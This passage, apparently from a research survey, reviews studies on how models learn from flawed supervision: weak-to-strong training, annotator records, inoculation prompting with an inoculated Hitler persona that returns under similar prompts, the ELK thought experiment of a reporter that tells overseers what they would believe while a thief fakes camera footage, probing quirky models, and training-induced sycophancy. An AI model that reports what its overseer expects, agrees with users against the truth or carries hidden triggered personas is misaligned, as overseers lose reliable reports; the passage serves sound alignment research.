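This is because a regression is most reliable near the average of its own training data. A student that cannot see the supervisor's group features learns the supervisor's average error on the student's own examples. If both training sets have the same mix of groups, this part of the error cancels out, as errors with hidden causes did in earlier sections. If the mixes differ, the student's examples are centered away from the supervisor's training average, so the error doesn't cancel, and more examples with the student's mix don't help.

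Suppose the minority makes up 40 percent of the supervisor's data, 10 percent of the student's and half of the test data. The supervisor's term is 0.1², or 0.01, and the student's is 0.3², or 0.09. If the groups are different enough, the student's larger term outweighs its other gains, and the student ends up less accurate than its supervisor. If the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's and student's data and the student has enough labels, the theory guarantees that the student is more accurate.

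Liu and colleagues tested this with five pretrained image models, training only a final classifier on top of each. They used four sets of images in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the correct answer. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear against water. With supervisors trained on balanced data, the students' gains in accuracy over their supervisors grew as the students' own data became more balanced. With supervisors trained on the original, skewed data, students gained on all four datasets when their own data were equally skewed, but these gains shrank as their data became more balanced. Since the supervisors stayed the same, the smaller gains mean that more balanced images made the students less accurate instead of counteracting the supervisors' bias.

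Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an image belongs to. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student trains again on only the examples it is most confident about. The second round uses a loss that, unlike ordinary log loss, caps the penalty for disagreeing with any one label. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and data mixes. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3 percent on a set of faces to 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9, a set of objects against various backgrounds. For the group with the lowest accuracy in Waterbirds, it was 21 percent.

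Burns and colleagues had tried similar ideas with less success. Keeping only the examples where the supervisor was most confident helped only when its labels were very poor, and a noise-resistant loss of the same kind gave no improvement on its own. Liu and colleagues select by the student's confidence instead. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, this selection tended to remove minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix. In that setting, accuracy fell more when the student used all the examples than when it went back to ordinary log loss.

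### Errors that the student already makes

A student may repeat its supervisor's mistake because it learned the mistake from the supervisor's labels, or because it would have made the same mistake anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked at the second possibility by comparing the two models before the student had seen any of those labels.

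Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82 percent of the questions. If they instead agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

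Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments. All students trained with the confidence loss. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, the correlation was −0.35. This is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

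Their data also include questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same strong model got right after training on true labels. Students answered 72 percent of these correctly. They repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28 percent or so, even though they had the ability to answer them and their loss was designed to prevent this.

Students also learned some things from their supervisors that the strong model did not learn from true labels. On questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model trained on true labels got wrong, students were right 42 percent of the time. A student that followed its supervisor less closely might copy fewer mistakes but would also lose some of these correct answers. These answers also show that the strong model's accuracy with true labels, the usual ceiling, isn't a real upper limit. On average, students started at 75.1 percent accuracy and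 reached 82.5 percent, compared with 86.3 percent for training on true labels. A student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the strong model trained on true labels got right would have reached 89.2 percent.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy, whereas Burns and colleagues, who found that larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors, kept the supervisor fixed and made the student larger. The two findings could both hold if a capable student shares few errors with a much weaker supervisor but many with one close to its own level. The evidence on similarity is correlational, because nobody has found a way to make a model's mistakes less like another's without also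 changing how capable it is.

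## What happens when a model is told who or what produced each label?

Many datasets record how each label was produced, including which annotator gave it, how long that person took, or which program generated it. A student that receives this record can learn and reproduce each source's labeling patterns. The record can also help the student trace errors to their source, making it less likely to attribute them to the content.

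### Annotators have habits that models can learn

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether a model performs better when its input identifies who wrote each example. They trained the language model BERT with and without the writer's ID in front of the text. They used two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, as well as MNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

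| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.001 |

The rise on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant.

Even without the ID, a model can find clues to the writer in the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognize the five most productive writers in each dataset from their examples alone. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers and about 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

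They also tested models on examples by writers absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five held-out groups of less productive writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy dropped because some people write harder questions or because the model had not trained on those people's examples. They moved 10 to 30 percent of a productive writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. On both question sets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which shows that the drop came from a lack of training examples by that writer. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

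The study shows that a model will use an annotator's habits when they help it predict the label, but it doesn't show that any label was wrong. These annotators wrote the examples themselves, so the model may have learned habits of phrasing that correlate with the right answer.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how individual annotators rated texts. Their data contain 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 people. For annotators in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it their ID improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID made little difference.

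For people who were not in the training data, neither kind of information helped. The earlier gains from demographics came mostly from annotators with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared, so the attributes worked as another ID. The model had learned what particular people do, and this did not carry over to others like them. (These ratings are matters of opinion, so an unusual one isn't necessarily an error.)

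An ID can also make predictions worse. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that pasting the ID into the text reduced one model's accuracy from 75.1 to 64.8 percent on a hate-speech dataset, and from 63.0 to 60.9 percent on an emotion dataset with 82 annotators. But when they gave each annotator a learned vector and added it to the model's representation of the text, accuracy on the emotion dataset rose to 70.0 percent. Both formats identify the annotator equally well, so the difference must come from how well the model can use them, as the theory of usable information would suggest. It is unclear why pasted IDs helped in the other two studies. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Geva and colleagues also used BERT.

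### Averaging over a cause or fixing its value

The earlier example of the two marking forms shows how a student can use a cause of label noise after training. One form in five is swapped. The teacher errs on 5 percent of essays with the usual form and 90 percent of essays with the swapped one. Suppose a student has learned how the teacher marks with each form and now has to judge a new essay.

If it uses the form that came with the essay, it is 80 percent accurate, as before. It could instead average its predictions over the two forms, in proportion to how common they are. The probability it gives to the correct mark is then

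0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

This is what the text-only student learned without seeing a form. The third option is to pretend that every essay came with the usual form, which gives the correct mark a probability of 95 percent.

Averaging and pretending both lead to the right answer on every essay here, but they would give different answers if the swapped form were common enough. If three in five forms were swapped, the average probability of the correct mark would be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44 percent. The averaging student, like the text-only student, would then get every essay wrong, while the student that pretends would still get every essay right.

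Fixing the cause at a harmless value is therefore more powerful than hiding it, but someone has to know which form is reliable. The student also needs to have seen each kind of essay marked on that form. If the school had printed every poetry assignment on swapped forms, the data would not show how the teacher marks poems on the usual form.

### Training with information that is missing later

*Privileged information* means features that are available during training but not at test time. If averaging over it just reproduces what a student would learn without it, it helps only when data are limited. A network trained on wrong labels may distort its representation of the content to fit them. If its input also shows that a careless annotator produced a label, it can use that information to fit the label instead.

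In *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022), Collier, Jenatton and colleagues trained two small networks to learn a wave-shaped curve from 2,500 points, about 30 percent of which had random values. Only one network received a flag marking the random points. The researchers then froze what each network had learned about the inputs and fitted a linear model on top, without the flag. The fit was nearly perfect for the network trained with the flag and much worse for the other. In a version with two classes, the classifier built on the network trained with the flag agreed with the ideal classifier 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for the other.

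Their method for larger networks, TRAM, combines the two stages:

1. A feature extractor turns the image or text into a representation, which is a list of numbers.
2. One output network, or head, receives the representation and the privileged information, and predicts the supervisor's label. Its errors adjust both the head itself and the feature extractor.
3. A second head receives only the representation and predicts the same label. Its errors adjust the second head but not the feature extractor.
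4. At test time, the system uses the second head and ignores the first.

The second head still learns the average response to the supervisor's labels. But it uses a representation that the first head has shaped, and the first head could account for some of the errors without changing how the network represents the content.

The more direct approach is to train one network with the privileged information, run it at test time with many sampled values of that information, and average the answers. This took 16,400 samples in one experiment, whereas TRAM needs no more computation at test time than an ordinary classifier. Direct averaging also usually draws the samples from the whole training set, which assumes that the privileged information is unrelated to the content. Collier and colleagues tested both methods on news comments, where this assumption is plainly false because the privileged information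 listed the social groups that each comment mentioned. Averaging was 97.8 percent accurate, the same as ordinary training, while TRAM reached 98.2 percent.

Their two image experiments show how much the method adds. CIFAR-10H contains photographs of ten kinds of object labelled by crowdworkers, along with each worker's ID, reaction time and experience. The labels for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, came from 16 image classifiers and one random guesser, and the privileged information was the labeller's ID and confidence.

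| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10H | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Average value of the privileged information at test time | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| Averaging the predictions over samples | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| TRAM | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Self-distillation, without privileged information | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8% | 73.8% |

The second row shows the danger of fixing privileged information at an arbitrary value. On ImageNet, using an average of many labellers' IDs made the network much less accurate than one trained without the information. The average does not correspond to any real labeller, and Collier and colleagues suggest that the network had seen few values like it.

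Self-distillation, a standard remedy for label noise, trains a new network on the predictions of an earlier one. It did as well as TRAM without using any information about the labellers, at noise levels where 79 percent of the CIFAR-10H labels and 68 percent of the ImageNet labels were correct. Combining the two methods gave the best results, although accuracy on CIFAR-10H varied by more than a point between runs.

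### Which records help and which do harm

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) made the test harder. If any annotator had mislabelled a CIFAR-10H photograph, they used one of the wrong labels, which left only 35 percent of the labels correct. With ten possible labels, the correct one can still be the most common. They did the same with CIFAR-10N, a similar dataset, where 60 percent remained correct. They then changed the information that the first head of TRAM received.

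| What the first head sees besides the image | Accuracy on CIFAR-10H | Accuracy on CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information (ordinary training) | 55.0% | 80.6% |
| The dataset's own information about annotators | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| Whether the label is wrong | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The supervisor's label | 38.3% | 48.9% |
| Whether the label is wrong and, if so, the wrong label | 67.8% | 89.3% |

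Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute these results to shortcuts. If the first head receives the supervisor's label, it can match every training label without using the image. The feature extractor then gets little useful training, and the second head is left with a poor representation. In the last row, the shortcut exists only for the wrong labels. The network can memorize those from the privileged information, but it still has to learn the correct ones from the images. Direct averaging showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10H, where accuracy was 29.5 percent when the network had the label and 74.4 percent when it had the shortcut for wrong labels only.

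On CIFAR-10H, the real annotator information worked slightly better than a perfect flag for wrong labels. The researchers suggest that a two-valued flag doesn't give the model enough information to memorize individual errors, while a combination of annotator ID and reaction time is more distinctive.

The weak result on CIFAR-10N is probably due to poor annotation records. The dataset reports annotators and labelling times only as averages over batches of images, which give little information about any single label. A perfect flag raised accuracy by seven points, so better records might have made TRAM useful there too.

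They also added a random vector, different for each image, to the privileged information. Accuracy rose from 64.9 to 66.8 percent on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5 to 83.9 percent on CIFAR-10N, even though these vectors contain nothing about annotators or errors. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving the network somewhere else to memorize wrong labels, rather than from telling it what caused them.

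The protection also depends on the network's size. A larger first head improved accuracy, but a larger feature extractor relied less on the privileged information, and beyond a certain size accuracy fell. With more capacity, the extractor could memorize the wrong labels from the images themselves. A record that protects a small student may therefore not protect a much more capable one as well.

A record of who or what produced each label can help only if it explains the errors without replacing the content. At test time, the record must also be absent or set to a value that means "no error". When Burns and colleagues wrote the weak supervisor's answer into every prompt, they gave the student a replacement for the content, and the student's gains over the supervisor almost disappeared.

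### Naming the cause in the prompt

Developers can describe the cause of label noise to a language model in words. In *inoculation prompting*, they train the model on flawed answers with an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. On new prompts, the model replied in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" attached to the Spanish half. When prompted without the instruction, the new model reliably replied in French. Like the printed form in the essay example, the instruction marked which examples came from which source.

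In most inoculation experiments, however, every flawed example carries the same instruction, and there may be no other examples. A feature that never varies cannot help a student predict labels within its training data. The instruction works because the pretrained model already associates it with the flaw. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob." Afterwards, that sentence protected the model about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The effect was weaker when they repeated the experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals. They propose that an instruction makes the flaw less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

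Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that training brings the flaw to the level found in the training data:

flaw after training = flaw before training + k × (flaw in the data − flaw that the instruction alone produces)

The first three levels refer to use without the instruction, and the fourth is how strongly the untrained model shows the flaw when asked for it. The factor k measures how far the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the model starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, the data are at 80, and k is 0.9. Training with an instruction that produces a level of 70 by itself leaves the model at 5 + 0.9 × (80 − 70), or 14. With an instruction that produces 20, the model ends at 59, and training without any instruction takes it to 80.

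Instructions that draw out the flaw more strongly should therefore protect better. In four of five tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction drew out the flaw and how well it protected the model was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction drew out the flaw beforehand, but several still protected the model, which the formula doesn't predict.

The formula does explain one kind of failure. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, hoping to teach it only empathy. An instruction to be playful prevented it from learning either, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the instruction accounted for both behaviours.

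Their experiment on restaurant reviews is closest to a supervisor error with a visible cause. They trained Llama 3 8B to score reviews from 0 to 4, using data selected so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this pattern. When an instruction during training said that reviews in the ambiance category score higher, the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern, given the best wording. Instructions that named food or shoe size worked much worse. But when the trained model received the ambiance instruction again at test time, it relied on the false pattern more than a model trained without the instruction.

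### The flaw can return

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how easily an inoculated flaw comes back. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. After plain training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies to a question that asked for that format.

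The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven gave Hitler's name in at most 1 percent of replies. The method failed in one of the ten models, which the researchers left out of the rest of the analysis. When tested with the instruction, the other nine gave Hitler's name almost every time, far more often than the models trained without it.

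A student that has learned to associate a flaw with a cause should show the flaw when the cause is present. More worryingly, other prompts also triggered the Hitler persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave Hitler's name, while others gave it in 90 percent of replies. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the persona. In the essay example, the student would reverse its marks whenever a form looked slightly unusual. The outcome also depends on the wording used in training. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona disappeared in every model and returned only under prompts very close to that one.

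*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts which bring back most of the flaw are those whose internal representations are closest to that of the inoculation prompt, which suggests that similarity inside the model is part of the explanation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word in place of an ordinary description and has the same problem, since negating the prompt often still triggers the flaw. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a variant intended to narrow the trigger. In one set-up, a model scored 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals when it received the inoculation prompt, but only 14.0 when it received different prompts directly requesting capitals.

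It also matters which model wrote the flawed answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them, and then tested it on unrelated questions. When the test included the same instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile if it had written the wrong trivia answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had. Under similar or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own answers gave no harmful or hostile ones. But in a repetition with two other models, training on a model's own answers substantially helped only one.

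Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models that learn to cheat on tasks and then behave badly elsewhere. An inoculation prompt reduced the spread of bad behaviour. The models were also trained on invented documents meant to give them a belief that would have the same effect. Their behaviour in tests suggested that they had acquired the belief, but this training did not reduce the spread.

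The method also has practical limits. The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution were correct was much less effective than telling it to "behave" that way. Their preliminary results also suggest that protection weakens with longer training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to draw out the flaw they name, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

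Inoculation also requires someone to know the flaw and describe it before training. TRAM requires less knowledge, since it can learn from IDs and reaction times which annotators are unreliable. But it needs a record that varies with the errors, so it can't help if every annotator makes the same mistake for a reason nobody recorded.

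## Will a model trained on human judgement report the truth or what the overseer would say?

When a supervisor errs for lack of evidence, other people with the same evidence will tend to make the same mistake, so comparing annotators doesn't expose it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what a model learns from such supervision if it has the missing evidence. Latent knowledge is their term for facts a model has worked out internally but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output.

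### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't understand the vault's machinery, so the system operates it. The system has a *predictor*, a model that takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses the predictor to evaluate many sequences, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

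Some of these sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it while a screen in front of the camera shows an untouched room. The predicted footage can look the same in both cases, but to predict it correctly when there is a theft, the predictor must in some form represent the thief putting up the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

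Developers can only train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for humans to notice. Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a human who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

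| What happens | What a human concludes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a clumsy thief taking it | It is gone | No | No |
| A skilled thief fakes the footage | It is there | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two rows. If it produces the human simulator, the reporter never flags a plan that fools the camera, so the owner is no safer than before.

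### If every human answer is correct

As long as the humans make no mistakes in training, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so more labels of the same kind can't separate them. Which reporter training produces then depends on *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject any proposal for which they can construct a counterexample. Their counterexamples therefore show that a failure is possible without showing that it is likely.

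One proposal is to penalize complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the human model has a fixed size, and the dictionary can grow with the predictor.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The people in this imaginary world see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move, flicker and collide. A translator must contain the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the simulator is the simpler program if the objects are large enough.

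Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation. The simulator has to infer what a person would conclude, whereas the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The translator's advantage disappears if the training questions require only easy inferences.

A related proposal favours reporters that read the early steps of the predictor's computation, before it has computed the footage. But sometimes the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could stop there and answer "safe".

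Developers could also look for odd patterns across many answers. In one worked case, one kind of plan often leads to reassuring footage for reasons people don't understand. A simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as rival explanations of the footage. It gives each a probability of 25 percent but gives only 0.5 percent to both happening together, which would be about 6 percent if the two were independent. A developer might notice this, but a more elaborate simulator could give answers without the pattern.

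The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. Some proposals would reward a reporter for giving different answers in situations that differ but produce identical footage, as the translator does. A simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and varying its answers arbitrarily. Others would penalize a reporter whose internal activity lets a second model predict human behaviour. A simulator with scrambled internal workings could pass that test too. Both counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, and nobody has established this for real models.

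### If some human answers are predictably wrong

When the training labels contain errors that a reporter can predict, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator because it reproduces those errors. The predictor's extra knowledge doesn't help to predict a label that a person based on the footage, just as the image added nothing in the hospital example once the student had the report. Given unlimited data, even a very rare predictable error would make the simulator the better fit, but when data is limited, the improvement in fit has to outweigh any additional complexity.

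We can roughly compare the translator and the simulator by adding the bits needed to describe each reporter to the bits needed to describe the labels given its predictions. This is an idealization, since training a neural network doesn't literally minimize this sum. In the example of the swapped marking forms, seeing the form saved 0.44 bits per label. If modelling the overseer saves as much, it saves 4,400 bits over 10,000 labels. The simulator then has the smaller total if describing it takes fewer than 4,400 bits more than describing the translator.

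That is 550 bytes, the length of a short paragraph. A model of a human mind would not fit into that, but a rule such as "reverse the mark on swapped forms" easily would. If describing the simulator took a million extra bits, it would take about 2.3 million labels to offset them. The extra bits are counted only once, while the saving grows with every label, so collecting more data of the same quality eventually favours the simulator.

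Careful labelling makes the saving much smaller. The next table assumes that the simulator predicts every error perfectly. It also assumes that the translator allows for the right overall error rate but can't predict which labels are wrong.

| Share of labels that are predictably wrong | Saving per label | Saving over 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 808 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 114 bits |
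| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 15 bits |

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues explain why they treat these errors as a secondary problem. They think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and that the two reporters would fit even perfect data equally well. A method with a built-in bias towards the translator would also tolerate some small number of errors, though no one can say how many until such a method exists. They contrast their view with that of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts more weight on data quality and argues that the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always be one that models the person.

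The appendix suggests several remedies:

- **A more forgiving loss.** Training could penalize an answer only if a human finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. An honest answer that merely differs from what the human would have said then costs nothing.
- **A critic.** Another model could point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and developers would leave out questions on which the human then becomes unsure.
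- **Fewer labels.** If 10,000 labels are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, because the training set will usually contain no errors at all.
- **A search for outliers.** If a few labels make the difference between the two reporters, they have an unusually large influence on the result. Developers could find them and either check them again or discard them.

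The last two remedies work better on occasional slips than on a misconception that every careful person shares. The critic could help with a shared misconception, but only if people recognize its warning as a reason for doubt. If all the remedies worked, reporting the truth and reporting what the overseer would say would again fit the labels equally well.

### Is the overseer harder to predict than the truth?

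Reading off a fact that the predictor has already computed seems easier than working out what a person would believe about it, but the reporter may not have to build its model of people from scratch. A predictor trained on a world with people in it already needs a good model of their behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. In the bit-counting comparison, predicting a person's beliefs then takes extra bits only to specify how to use that model, rather than to describe a human mind.

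A reporter could also fit the errors in its data without simulating the people who labelled it. If people misjudge one type of scene, a translator with one added exception matches their labels as well as a full simulator does. The translator is much less dangerous, because it would still report a new kind of tampering. Predictable errors in the labels therefore favour a reporter that copies those errors, but not necessarily one that models the overseer in general.

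Larger students copied fewer of a weak model's errors, which also seems to count against the worry. But those students had never learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably have learned to predict people from human text. Burns and colleagues call this a difference in *imitation saliency*, or how prominent the supervisor's behaviour is in what a student has already learned.

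They also point to a difference they call pretraining leakage. Many of their tasks, or close relatives of them, probably appeared in the students' pretraining text, which makes the right answers easier to bring out. Knowledge beyond what any human has may not appear in text. Both differences would make their results look better than those people would get when supervising models more capable than themselves. As one check, they suggest having third graders supervise the strongest current models.

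Another of their experiments supports the idea that salience matters. Students first learned to predict the text of chatbot answers, without the preferences, and then learned to predict which answers people prefer. The extra training raised the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even compared with a ceiling model that had received the same training. Making the task more familiar helped students go beyond their supervisor. By the same reasoning, a student more familiar with its supervisor's habits might copy more of them, as happened in the extreme case where the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

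### Models that contain both answers

A model that gives an overseer's wrong answer may have copied a pattern of errors, may be simulating what the overseer believes, or may be agreeing with something in the prompt. Christiano and colleagues fear simulation, which would carry over to situations where the overseer is fooled in ways that training never included.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that had learned both right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. The label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, and thinks one sentence contradicts another whenever the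 second contains a word such as "not".

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations, using only prompts with Alice. For these prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. This is a small version of the problem of telling the translator from the simulator. Prompts with Bob distinguish the two possibilities because the model gives Bob's answer instead of the correct one. On these prompts, most probes in the middle layers still gave the correct answer, while some in later layers followed the model's output.

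The best probing method recovered 89 percent of the gap in ROC-AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probes scored 79 out of 100, compared with 53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 87 for one trained on the correct answers, recovering about 75 percent of the gap. The researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer on questions like its training examples, which requires no information about Bob.

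The study also tested contrast consistent search, which uses almost no labels and looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. These probes rarely switched to following the model's output, but they recovered only 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. A separate detector learned what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.95.

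A name in the prompt determined when these models copied errors. They didn't need a model of an overseer, because Bob is just a label for a fixed rule, with no evidence or beliefs. The experiment shows that correct answers can remain readable inside a model that has learned to give wrong ones. But the conditions were favourable, since half of each model's training taught it to answer correctly as Alice. A model trained on human judgements about questions that people can't check gets no such training on those questions.

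### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they already think, even if it is wrong. Mallen and colleagues cite research from 2023 by Sharma and others on this habit in AI assistants, and consider human feedback a likely cause. A recent experiment by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, studies the habit in a very simple setting. A language model with 7 billion parameters sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and has to say whether the answer is correct. Its reward depends on how suggestible a simulated evaluator is, which the researchers express as a number s:

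| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. For some models, each prompt included a label stating s. For others, the label was random or absent. The accurate label reveals a cause of the evaluator's errors, so a model that can use it gets the most reward by rejecting wrong answers when s is below 1 and accepting them when s is above 1. Without the accurate label, and assuming that all values of s were equally likely, accepting a wrong answer received an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it. The reward therefore did not discourage a model that already agreed with users from continuing to do so.

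| Model | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels, then told that suggestibility is zero | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures in the first row add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the researchers counted false positives as a share of all questions and that the original model called almost every answer correct. The model had this habit before it was trained on the flawed reward, and the training did not remove it. The habit is agreement with a cue, because the model can approve whatever the user wrote without modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

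The models trained with correct labels used a fact about their evaluator. They accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator, and at test time they became stricter when the label gave a level of suggestibility below any in training. This is a step towards modelling an overseer, but the prompt stated the relevant fact, so the models never had to infer what anyone would believe. The result also varied widely between training runs. In six of the nine, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it kept its original habit.

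Harris and colleagues ran a similar test with political writing. They trained a model on slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased articles, although no training article had that label. It treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0 percent, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The judge was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have influenced the scores.

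### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Chatbots usually learn from human preferences rather than from labelled facts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce attempts that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of each attempt.

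Let s be everything that happened in an attempt, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part that the human observed. The human forms a belief about what happened and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns, up to a constant,

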